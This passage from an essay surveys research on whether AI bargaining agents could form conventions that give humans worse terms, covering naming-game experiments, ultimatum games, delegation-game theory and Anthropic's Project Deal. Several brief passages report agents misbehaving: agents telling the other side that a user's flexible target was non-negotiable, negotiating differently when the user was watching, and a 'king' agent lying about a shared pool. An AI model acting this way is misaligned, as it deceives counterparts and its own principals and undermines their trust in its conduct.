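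Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the models are generous because training them to be polite and helpful has made them too accommodating. The models' stated reasons often mention the risk of rejection, which suggests another explanation, that they have learned from human text that people turn down unfair offers. DeepSeek's advice fits this explanation, since it recommended offering an AI about 10% and a person nearly half. Araujo and Uhlig caution that these stated reasons may not reveal what produced an offer.

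If models are generous because people refuse low offers, human bakers have some protection as long as they keep refusing. But an agent that learned from its own deals would lower its offers if it found that people in its market accepted less. Generosity that came from politeness would not depend on what people accept, though a firm would have a reason to remove it. Assuming that people accept any offer of 25% or more, Araujo and Uhlig calculate that most of the models gave up a large part of what they could have earned as proposers.

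All of these offers were single decisions with imaginary money and an imaginary responder. They measure the attitude a model might bring to a market before it has any experience there. If learning then amplifies that attitude, agents that start out generous to humans could help establish a convention that favours humans.

### People and AI agents in the same negotiation

A direct test would have people and AI agents bargain with each other repeatedly for real money. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) came close in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They had 216 people and several kinds of AI agent play the same game, but people played only with people, and each kind of agent played only with its own kind.

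In the game Qian and colleagues used, three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everybody. Each of the other colours has a private value to each player, between 10 cents and a dollar, so players can gain by trading chips they value little for chips they value more. Players take turns proposing trades, nine in total, and the human participants kept what they gained. The researchers then gave language models the same starting positions. They also tested agents written specifically for the game, which estimate the other players' private values and choose the proposal with the highest expected gain.

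In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and language-model agents 62%. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed cautious trades that gave the other players a good deal, which they usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fair but were refused more often. The purpose-built agents made selfish proposals, which the other players often rejected, but still did best, with 74% to 80% of the possible gain across the versions of the game.

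If GPT-4o kept this style against people, they might well do better than it. Opponents like the purpose-built agents could be much tougher on them. But a human's refusals might also change how an agent plays, which can't be tested in homogeneous groups. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri's labelling experiment has a similar gap, because every player labelled as an AI was actually a person.

The contrast between GPT-4o and the purpose-built agents also suggests that an agent's design may affect a human counterpart more than any attitude it has towards humans. An agent that pushes everyone equally hard has no class convention, but people could still get less from it than other AI agents do if those agents are better at judging when to refuse.

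## Whether AI agents converge on conventions as the models assume

A convention has to form among many agents, so a single AI agent that treats humans worse does not make one. In the simulation by Axtell, Epstein and Young, conventions formed as many separate players learned, none with a built-in leaning towards either group. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that classic simulated agents of this kind follow hand-coded rules and have no background knowledge, whereas language-model agents have a great deal. Language-model agents also learn differently, and thousands of them may run on the same model.

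### How deployed agents differ from simulated learners

A language model's replies depend on the text it receives and on its weights, the numbers its developer sets during training. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so an agent can use what happens within a task but learns from earlier deals only if somebody gives it a record of them, such as the wholesaler's sales log. Without a log, the wholesaler's agent starts its thousandth negotiation as it started its first. It then can't develop a custom from its deals, although training may already have given it one.

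Agents that share weights behave almost like a single learner. Suppose wholesalers' agents and bakers are dividing £10, and all the agents settle for £5. If more than 40% of the agents began to insist on £7, the bakers' best claim would fall to £3. Separate learners would pass that threshold only after a long run of accidents, but if half of the agents ran on one model, a single update could push them past it in a day. Once bakers claimed £3, the other agents would profit from claiming £7 too. Reversing the update would then return only half of the agents to £5, which would not restore equal shares, because bakers gain by claiming £5 only if more than 60% of the agents will settle for it.

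An agent without a log would also be slower to change its demands than a simulated player. It would keep insisting on £7 from bakers who still claimed £5, losing every one of those sales, until the bakers gave in or its owner noticed.

The bargaining models include nothing like retraining, which can wipe out a habit because a new model may behave quite differently from the one it replaces. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* measured how often language models cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The rate fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A change that large might end a custom among wholesalers' agents.

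Retraining could also make a custom permanent. If a developer trained its next model on records of deals in which humans accepted £3, the new model might open by claiming £7 even for a wholesaler that kept no log. No experiment has tested this for bargaining.

### What happens when copies of a model have to agree on a name

Most of the evidence on conventions among language models comes from the naming game, in which two players each pick a name from a list and gain points if they pick the same one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play it in random pairs, with ten letters as the names. Both agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent saw its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

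Every group settled on a single letter. In three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this took no more than 15 rounds, and groups of 200 were about as fast as groups of 24. All agents in a group ran on the same model.

Some letters were more likely than others to become the convention. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent picked A before it had interacted with any others. This kind of initial preference is called a prior. But groups also favoured certain letters when individual agents had no measurable initial preference.

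The cause is how a model responds to its history. Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only two letters, M and Q, and it chose M in 50.8% of first interactions, which is consistent with no preference. By the third interaction, agents whose histories were identical except that M and Q were swapped no longer chose the corresponding letters at the same rates. Each row of the table gives a history that might lead an agent to pick a certain letter, and how often the agent picked that letter when it was M and when it was Q.

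| First two interactions | Picks the letter if it is M | Picks the letter if it is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent played the letter and its partner did not, then the reverse | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Both played the other letter, then only the partner played this one | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Only the partner played the letter, then both did | 100% | 99.6% |
| Both played the letter twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the advantage in every row. Agents therefore play M slightly more often, which gives their partners more memories of M, and the advantage grows until the whole group uses M. A developer who tested one agent at a time, with an empty memory, would not have found this advantage.

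Something similar could happen when agents bargain over shares of a pie. A model might make the same opening offer to humans and machines, but lower its offer faster after a human accepts a bad deal than after a machine does. Most experiments on how models treat humans record only one-off offers, so they cannot detect this.

### Why chance matters less in large groups

Chance decides which of two equally powerful groups gets the larger share in the bargaining simulations, but it may decide very little in a large population of copies of one model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had to agree on one word from pairs such as "her" and "his". They calculated how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations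 of any size without running the model for each choice.

As populations grew, a larger share of runs ended on the same word. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest population shown to 100% in the largest. Above a certain size, every run that reached agreement ended on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

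Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one individual agents preferred. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The outcome also varied by model. Populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", and populations of Qwen and Phi on "her", although agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning at the start.

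If shares of a pie follow the same pattern, the losing class would depend on which model the agents run on, and a bad outcome would recur every time a new market started. A developer that can read its model's output probabilities could predict this outcome by running this kind of simulation before release, which nobody can do for a human society.

### Agreement before any negotiation

A prior can be so strong that agents have nothing to negotiate. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a naming game with 24 agents and ten names on twelve small open models. Ten models formed conventions, six of them by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the benchmark could register one. Bin Tareaf had detailed records for five of these six, and in all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of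 the first 20 interactions. Random choices would match one time in ten.

Those agents had all seen the names in the same order, so they might have picked whatever came first. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models now needed between 75 and 129 interactions, but they still settled on the same name as before. The shared order had reduced the negotiation needed to agree, but the preference for that name came from the models themselves. Even with shuffled lists, every model that converged did so at least twice as fast as a standard simulation without language models, which takes about 2,000 interactions.

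In a task where agents divide points, Chen found that groups of GPT-6 Astra agents split them equally because every agent opened with an equal split, so no agent ever saw anything else. When Chen showed Astra agents only others' choices from an invented history of favouritism, they gave their own group 5.0 points more than the other. When they saw only their own supposed choices, the difference was 0.2. Equal treatment among these agents therefore depends on an opening move that all copies share, and agents from another model might disrupt it by opening differently.

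Some models also pick up a pattern much faster than the players in the bargaining simulations, who took many periods to form a habit. In Chen's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra reached their full level of favouritism after two rounds, while several others were still becoming more biased after ten.

### How many dissenters it takes to change a convention

If conventions among AI agents worked like those among people, a similar share of dissenters should be able to overturn them. Damon Centola and colleagues found in 2018 that a group of people playing a naming game gave up its convention once between 21% and 25% of its members consistently used another name. Bin Tareaf repeated this with language models and estimated a tipping point for seven of them. Two switched at 20%, just below the human range, but the other five needed 30% or 40%. Two more models kept their convention against every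 minority tested, up to 40%.

The necessary share varied even more in the experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, from 2% in Llama 3 to 67% in Llama 2. It was smaller when dissenters promoted the name a model favoured than when they opposed it. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started with the less favoured name abandoned it without any dissenters.

These results suggest that shared priors explain more of the agreement than gradual evolution does. If conventions came only from accidents that later players copied, any name could win, and every established name would be equally hard to dislodge. Interaction still matters, since shuffling the lists slowed agreement and groups sometimes overruled their members' preferences. But the outcome of that interaction also depends mostly on the models' weights, at least in large groups.

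This makes the 29% figure from the flour market an unreliable guide for bakers who want to resist bad terms. The figure assumes that wholesalers' agents give way as soon as doing so earns them more. Agents that strongly favour £7 might hold out against far more bakers, while agents that favour equal shares might give in to only a few.

### Networks, memory and markets with several models

The studies above let any two agents meet. In a real market, a baker deals with only a few suppliers, and agents may run on different models. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) placed 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks where each could interact with only three neighbours. Agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions. The model had no clear preference among the ten letters at the start.

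Over 432 runs, agents soon agreed on a letter with their neighbours, but often not with the whole network. After about 200 interactions, half of the runs had at most three letters in use, and only a minority had a single one. More letters remained in use when networks were made up of tight clusters or when agents had longer memories. With a memory of ten, clustered networks settled after about 190 interactions, compared with 615 in the others, but different clusters settled on different letters.

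As in the simulations of players on a grid, this suggests that agents would form several local customs rather than a single convention against humans, especially if they keep long sales logs. A baker who got bad terms in one part of the market could then look for a supplier in another.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested which of two learning rules better described the agents. Under the first, which is close to the best-reply rule of Axtell and colleagues, an agent chooses the letter its partners used most in recent interactions. Under the second, which is closer to Weisbuch's rule, an agent chooses the letter that has earned it the most. The first rule fitted better at every memory length. This matters because, from an unbiased start, unequal shares sometimes arose under the best-reply rule but never under Weisbuch's. The evidence is modest, though, because players earn points only by matching,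 so the two rules often lead to the same choice.

A market with several models might still behave much like one with a single model. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed two other models 240 of the histories that Gemini agents had faced. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 94%. These histories often pointed to an obvious answer, so the result shows that the models learn in a similar way but does not establish that they share leanings. In the word-pair simulations, different models with similar starting points reached opposite conventions.

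### Whether the agents recognise the experiment

Language models are trained on the research that these experiments imitate. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) described the naming game to 14 models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a choice that has succeeded. Barrie and Törnberg argue that agents may be reproducing a published result instead of developing a convention.

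Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that all the models they tested interpreted the game as having one partner rather than a group. If each pair had kept the first name it agreed on, as the models recommended, the group would have stayed divided. They also argued that a memorised strategy would not lead agents to abandon an established name when a minority uses another.

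The reply makes it unlikely that the agents are only reciting what they learned in training, but that knowledge could still help them agree faster. Because the agents would share it from the start, Barrie and Törnberg's objection counts more against the claim that conventions evolve gradually than against the claim that agents have conventions.

### Whether agents respond to what a choice pays

Apart from occasional random claims, players in the model of Axtell and colleagues make the claim with the highest expected payoff. Bin Tareaf tested whether language models similarly choose the higher payoff as responders in an ultimatum game over 100 points. In one version, rejecting an offer gave the responder 40 points, so a player who cares about points should refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

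Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek's R1, did this. It was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen3 32B began to refuse low offers, but its threshold was about a third of the total, which is typical of people in the ordinary game. Three models showed no clear threshold.

A baker's agent running such a model would negotiate poorly. A good alternative supplier protects the baker only if the agent rejects worse offers. But these models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers 25 models, many of them much larger, and reports that they come close to the theoretical predictions in auctions and other competitive games. The assumption that agents follow payoffs is therefore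 more realistic for capable models than for small ones.

### Unequal shares among copies with unequal power

The choice of a name doesn't favor one agent over another, so researchers need other games to study unequal division. In Borah (2026), *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four copies of a model took money from a common pool for up to 12 rounds. The pool started at $120, and whatever remained after each round doubled, up to a maximum of $120. An agent that took $3 gained 25 cents overall and cost each of the others 75 cents.

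In the equal version, each agent could take up to $30 a round. In another version, three "peasants" took their money first, and a "king" could then take any amount of what was left. Across eleven models, an index of equality in the agents' earnings was 14.6% lower with a king than under equal rules, and 28.6% lower when the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool.

Models used the same power very differently. GPT-4o's king took about 30% of what was left in each round, and the pool lasted for all 12 rounds. GPT-4o mini's king took 96%, and the pool collapsed almost immediately, even though GPT-4o mini had preserved the pool in every run under equal rules.

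Copies of one model can thus end up with very unequal shares if they occupy different positions, but this is not evidence of a class convention. The king got more because it moved last and had the right to take what remained, and the peasants could not refuse. In a class convention, either party could make the deal fail. The kings also often destroyed the source of their own income, whereas the side that gets 7 in the demand game can go on getting it.

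### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have had language models play a repeated demand game with visible tags, which would be the most direct test of whether they form class conventions. Several studies have used the game without tags.

In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), agents divided 100 gold coins over several rounds. Their first claims fitted within the total, as theory predicts, but after they had won some coins, their claims exceeded it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* had pairs of different models divide a dollar five times. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Anthropic's models claimed between 32% and 41% of the pie, and OpenAI's newest models claimed more. Someone whose agent ran on Claude might get a smaller share than someone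 whose agent ran on GPT. But these models had no information about whom they were facing, so the difference is a habit of each model and not a response to a tag.

Results from the naming game don't show whether AI agents would form classes in the demand game, because everyone in the naming game wants the same thing. Any name works as well as any other once all players use it, so nobody has a reason to resist. In the demand game, a baker who gets £3 would prefer an equal split and may hold out for it. An equal split is also an obvious solution, while no letter in a list stands out in the same way. Models that settle quickly on a letter might settle just as quickly on 5–5 and never form classes.

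Shared priors also affect the two games differently. If all copies of a model lean towards the letter A, they match at once, but if they all lean towards claiming 7, every deal between them fails. A prior can produce a 7–3 convention only if it leads agents to claim different amounts depending on the tag, and naming games without tags don't test whether it does.

Two experiments with tags come closer. Chen's agents carried group labels and shared out points at a loss to themselves, but the recipients could not refuse. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents from several model families exchanged messages and tried to agree. They split into factions when they could see labels, even arbitrary colours, but not otherwise. When the researchers attached false labels, the factions followed the labels far more than the true model families. Tags can therefore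 determine which agents agree with each other. These agents had nothing to divide, so the experiment does not show whether one faction would accept less than another.

A tagged demand game would have to deal with the problem of recognition, which is probably worse in bargaining than in naming. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models cited the published literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer rewarded, as Bin Tareaf did, would help to separate recitation from learning. Researchers would also need to know what the agents expect, and *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that experiments on social norms among language models should measure expectations as well as actions. An agent may claim 3 because it expects its partner to claim 7, which is following a convention,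 or it may claim 3 from everybody out of caution.

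## The objection that the conflict is between the people behind the agents

If wholesalers' agents came to charge human bakers £97 for a pallet of flour and other agents £95, the extra £2 would go to the wholesalers, not to the agents. The wholesalers are people, or companies that people own. A critic can therefore accept that such a convention might form and still deny that humans would be losing to machines, because the bakers would be losing to the wholesalers.

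Economists and lawyers already tend to describe AI agents this way. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how agents could change digital markets, defines them as systems that act "on behalf of human principals". It treats demand for them as derived demand, meaning people want an agent for the deals it brings, as a bakery wants flour to make bread. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the law of agency, under which an agent acts for its principal and under the principal's control. On either account, if a wholesaler's agent takes 7 out of 10 from a baker, the wholesaler has taken the 7 and the agent is its new tool for doing so.

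The objection comes in several versions. The mildest is that people as a whole lose nothing when money moves from one person to another. A stronger version is that AI agents add nothing of their own to the conflict, so it is wrong to describe it as "humans against machines." A more practical version is that if people lose because they have no agent, they should get one.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a mathematical model that suits this view. In a delegation game, each person, called a principal, has one agent, and only the agents can act. Each outcome has payoffs for the agents, which make up the agent game and represent whatever goals the agents actually pursue, and separate payoffs for the principals, which make up the principal game.

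In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway if it is alone there and 3 if the other car takes it too, while the beachfront road scores 2 alone and 0 shared. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does, so both take it and score 3 each, although they would average 4 if they split up. This is a failure of cooperation, and if one passenger would have preferred the view, there is also a failure of control.

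Sourbut and colleagues divide both kinds of failure into problems of alignment (what the agents want) and problems of capability (how well they get it). This gives four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | An agent's preferences with its principal's | They are identical |
| Individual capability | What an agent gets with the best and worst it could have got, given the others' choices | It replies as well as possible |
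| Collective alignment | Each agent's preferences with the agents' overall welfare | All agents want the same outcomes |
| Collective capability | The agents' total payoff with the worst equilibrium and the best possible total | They reach the best possible total |

To measure individual alignment, the researchers first put the agent's and the principal's payoffs on a common scale, since doubling every payoff or adding 10 to each one doesn't change any preferences. The score is 1 minus half the distance between the two sets of payoffs, so it is 0 when the agent and the principal want opposite things.

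Perfect control means that individual alignment and individual capability are both 1, so the agent game has the same equilibria as the principal game. If the agents of a wholesaler and a baker settle at 7–3, the wholesaler and the baker could have settled there without them. Every outcome for the agents is an outcome for the principals, so a complete account of who gained and who lost need only mention the principals.

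But perfect control does not make the outcome fair. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even if the agents also cooperate perfectly, the result is only guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning no principal could get more without another getting less. Splits of 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7 all qualify. Suppose the wholesaler's agent scores two points for every pound its principal gets, and the baker's agent scores one. Each agent's score rises with its principal's money, so both are perfectly aligned. But if they cooperate to maximise their combined score, they will choose 7–3 in the wholesaler's favour, which scores 17, over 5–5, which scores 15.

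### The people who have no agent

Only agents can act in a delegation game, so it leaves out people who bargain for themselves. A simple calculation can include them. Suppose 100 people meet in random pairs and each pair divides a pie of 10. Ninety use agents and ten do not. An agent paired with a person who has no agent takes 7 of the 10, and all other pairs split evenly.

A person with an agent gets 5 when meeting any of the 89 others who have agents and 7 when meeting any of the ten who do not, so the average is (89 × 5 + 10 × 7) / 99, or about 5.20. A person without an agent gets 3 when meeting any of the 90 people who have one and 5 when meeting any of the nine others who do not, so the average is (90 × 3 + 9 × 5) / 99, or about 3.18. The 50 pairs still divide a total of 500. The table shows how the averages change as more people have agents.

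| People with agents | Average with an agent | Average without | Total moved between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.82 | 4.80 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 6.01 | 3.99 | 50.5 |
| 90 | 5.20 | 3.18 | 18.2 |
| 99 | 5.02 | 3.00 | 2.0 |

The objection is right that the total stays the same, at 500 in every row. But the ten people in the third row have lost more than a third of their income from these deals. Each of them loses 1.82, and nine others gain about 0.20 each as a result. If the ten are also poorer, as people without agents may well be, the money probably matters more to them than to those who gain it, so total wellbeing can fall even though total money doesn't.

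The loss per person is largest when almost everybody has an agent. The total transfer is then small, so a study that measured only the total could miss this loss. Most people would also have little reason to notice it, since their own deals would be close to even.

In this example, an agent is worth 2 per deal, however many people already have one. It raises a person's share from 3 to 5 against people with agents, and from 5 to 7 against people without them. Everyone would therefore pay up to 2 per deal for an agent. But once everyone has one, both sides of every deal get 5 again, and everyone is worse off by what they paid. At a price of 1 per deal, each person keeps 4, and the companies that supply the agents get 100 of the 500. This resembles the "gate tax" that Laurito and colleagues describe, although the calculation ignores the time and effort that agents save.

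### A convention that no principal chose

One reply to the objection is that a quarrel between people usually involves someone who wants something and could stop wanting it. There may be no such person behind a convention among agents. Every wholesaler may have asked only for a good price, and no wholesaler can end the convention alone.

The critic can answer that conventions among humans can also arise without a plan. Few husbands designed the division of housework that O'Connor describes, yet the conflict over it is still between men and women. Wholesalers who did not choose a custom can still benefit from it, and a government could tax them or require them to offer everyone the same terms. The absence of a plan affects who is to blame and how hard the custom is to end, but it does not make the agents a party to the conflict.

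People can also reach an outcome none of them wants even when each chooses deliberately. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of an agent as a game that principals play before any bargaining. In their illustration, two principals each choose between a good, expensive model and a cheap one, and one of them also decides whether to give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the total value to be divided, while the tool both increases that value and shifts bargaining power to its owner.

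Each principal does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also does best with the tool. Both end up with 3.90. With good models and no tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23. A platform that banned the tool would raise the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but leave the second principal slightly worse off, with 3.85 instead of 3.90.

Madmon and Tennenholtz repeated the exercise with payoffs from a large set of bargaining games between 13 language models. When both sides chose freely, the game had a single equilibrium, in which they chose two different Claude models. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models, excluding one outdated version, raised the combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and rewarding principals when both sides followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%. The models date from 2025 or earlier,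 so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method shows that principals can do badly because of the agents they choose, even when the agents share no convention.

### Bad outcomes under perfect control

In Lemma 2, Sourbut and colleagues prove more generally that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable, the only equilibrium can leave the principals with almost none of the welfare they could have had. The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma. The symmetrical version below fits the proof, where *x* is any small positive number.

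| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 − *x*/2, 1 − *x*/2 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1, 0 | ***x*/2, *x*/2** |

A might stand for describing goods honestly and B for exaggerating. Whatever the other agent does, B gives its principal a slightly higher payoff, so both agents play B. If *x* is 0.02, each principal gets 0.01, when each would have got 0.99 if both agents had played A. The shortfall is 1 − *x*, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best payoffs. It approaches 1 as *x* approaches 0.

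Slightly imperfect agents can do badly even in games that would otherwise go well. Another of the proofs describes a game whose only true equilibrium gives everyone the maximum payoff. Agents that fall slightly short of the best payoff available to them can still settle on an outcome close to the minimum, because the best payoff available there is also tiny.

Lemma 2 shows that principals can do badly even when their agents are faithful, but not that a class convention wastes anything. In the demand game, 7–3 and 5–5 both distribute the whole pie, so the shortfall by this measure is zero in both cases. It is also zero in the market with 90 agents, where the measure does not register the losses of the ten. Two people in the same prisoner's dilemma would do just as badly without agents, so the critic can still say that the problem lies in the game.

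People do not perfectly control real agents, and their control may weaken further when agents hire other agents. Still, the lemma shows that better control alone would not be enough.

### Principals who want a tougher agent

Some principals may want an agent that bargains differently from how they would. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to 20 but is resolved not to go above 16. A seller who believes this has to choose between 16 and no sale. Most people find such a resolution hard to keep. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, credit Schelling with noticing that delegation can help. He wrote in 1960 that it may be "rational for a rational player to select irrational agents". Economists call this strategic delegation.

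In the flour market, a baker who would accept 3 rather than lose a sale might prefer an agent that always refuses 3. This works if the wholesaler knows that the agent will not accept 3 and that the baker cannot overrule it. But the wholesaler can do the same, and two agents that both insist on 7 get nothing.

Suppose each principal chooses between a tough agent, which always claims 7 out of 10, and a flexible one, which splits evenly with other flexible agents and accepts 3 from a tough one. If nobody else has a tough agent, a principal gains by choosing one. If 40% of agents are tough, both kinds earn 4.2 on average and nobody gains by switching. At that point, 16% of deals fail, and everyone earns less on average than the 5 they would get if all agents were flexible.

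Strategic delegation gives the objection some of its best support, because a person deliberately sets up the hard bargaining. It also gives wholesalers a reason to keep a class convention they never asked for. An agent that insists on 7 from everyone loses its deals with other tough agents. It can avoid those losses by insisting on 7 only from people who are likely to give in, and "human" may be the tag that identifies them.

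Language-model agents do not yet seem to be reliable instruments for this. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Goods from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from higher asking prices. When the analysis controlled for asking price, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less.

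Agents can become tougher without being asked to. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares negotiations with and without the user present. With the user there, agents made significantly smaller concessions in six of seven games and held out for longer, averaging 5.0 offers instead of 2.9. They also turned flexible wishes into fixed demands. One user described a figure as a strong target but not a minimum, and the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable. Such claims were almost unrelated to the quality of the final deal. An agent that only pretends it can't concede more may not gain what Schelling's buyer gains from a resolution the seller believes.

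A commitment made through an agent can also be beneficial. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which delegating to an agent kept participants from changing course out of emotion in response to others' actions. In one of these experiments, however, the participants' gains were very unequal, and most said they would rather have played the game themselves.

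### One model that serves many principals

Sourbut and colleagues assume that every principal has a separate agent. In practice, one developer's model may bargain for thousands of wholesalers, and for bakers too. No single wholesaler then decides how its agent treats humans. A wholesaler that disliked the custom could switch models, but the alternatives might follow the same custom.

The developer may also have its own interests. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose objectives an agent may serve alongside its user's. For example, a baker's agent might steer orders to wholesalers that pay the platform a commission. A delegation game would represent this as imperfect individual alignment but would not show who benefits.

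A developer with customers on both sides of the market has little reason to favour wholesalers over bakers who use its agents. It has even less reason to protect bakers who don't use agents, since bad terms for them make its product more attractive. In the calculation above, the convention makes an agent worth 2 per deal, when it would otherwise be worth nothing beyond its convenience. Nobody has shown that a developer has acted on this incentive.

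The critic is strictly correct to count the developer as one more person or company in the dispute, but that doesn't mean the baker has any practical way to hold the developer or the wholesaler responsible. Kolt argues that the usual ways to keep an agent loyal (incentives, monitoring and legal enforcement) may not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. These remedies also mostly protect the agent's own principal, not the person dealing directly with the agent on the other side.

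On the other hand, a regulator could more easily get thousands of wholesalers to change their claims at once if they all used the same few models.

### Gains that nobody receives

The claim that one person's loss is another's gain is also false if deals collapse. Besides its three fixed equilibria, the demand game has one in which each side randomly claims 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. About a third of deals then fail, and each side averages 3 out of a pie of 10.

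Mistakes about tags can waste more than a class convention transfers. In the market with 90 agents, suppose each agent mistakes one in ten of the other agents for a human and claims 7 from it. About 19% of deals between agents then fail because at least one side asks for too much. The 100 people lose about 77 of their 500, compared with the 18 that the convention moves from one group to the other. Represented people average about 4.35, less than the 5 they would get without a convention, so both groups are worse off.

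Agents that learned from their results should soon abandon this habit, because they would earn more by claiming 5 from anyone who looked human. Agents that picked up the habit in training and kept no record of their deals might continue with it. Their principals and the people who bargained directly with these agents would then share an interest in getting rid of it.

In experiments, agents sometimes waste gains, though not because of class conventions. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents bought and sold while one side knew more than the other. In one setting, a moderate gap in information reduced the agreement rate to almost zero, but smaller gaps sometimes made little difference.

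More capable models avoid at least one kind of error. In the simulated supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents agreed to a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 22.4% of deals between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-range models and none between the best. As better models spread, the critic's assumption that money only changes hands should become more accurate for this kind of mistake. Better agents could still fail to agree, especially if their principals chose them for toughness.

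Gains could also go to purposes that serve no principal. In a harmless example from Project Deal, one employee told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a present for itself. The agent offered one of her colleagues $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, which Anthropic now keeps in its office on Claude's behalf. The employee had given permission, and her colleague got the money. People as a whole would lose only if agents devoted resources to such purposes on a large scale, perhaps because of incentives that no principal intended.

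### Whether everyone should have an agent

If the ten people in the example lose because they bargain for themselves, the obvious remedy is to give them agents. All 100 people would then get 5, and a convention against humans would no longer harm anyone. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar policy called universal basic agency, which would entitle every citizen to a sufficiently good AI agent. A government could provide a public agent or subsidise private ones.

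Agents might leave some people better off. Sharp and colleagues point out that agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and fill in forms for people who cannot afford expert help. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could also weaken online platforms' power over their users. It leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than existing inequalities.

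The remedy depends on people using the agents available to them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies people who could negotiate with an AI adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. It tentatively finds that people prefer the adviser because they keep control, even where full delegation might earn them more. Some rejected the AI altogether because they did not trust it. A baker who takes advice from an AI but makes the offers personally is still a human dealing directly with the other side.

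Sharp and colleagues distinguish three ways in which access can be unequal, namely whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run at once. Giving everyone a basic agent would address only the first. They note that these disparities remain largely unmeasured outside the laboratory, but some experiments show the losses that differences in quality can cause.

Project Deal provides the most realistic evidence so far, because its participants exchanged real goods. Anthropic ran four copies of the same market in December 2025. In two, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the others, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth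 of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant an even deal, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred the goods Haiku had traded for them. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and the market was not very competitive. But if people cannot tell that they have a poor agent, they have little reason to demand a better one.

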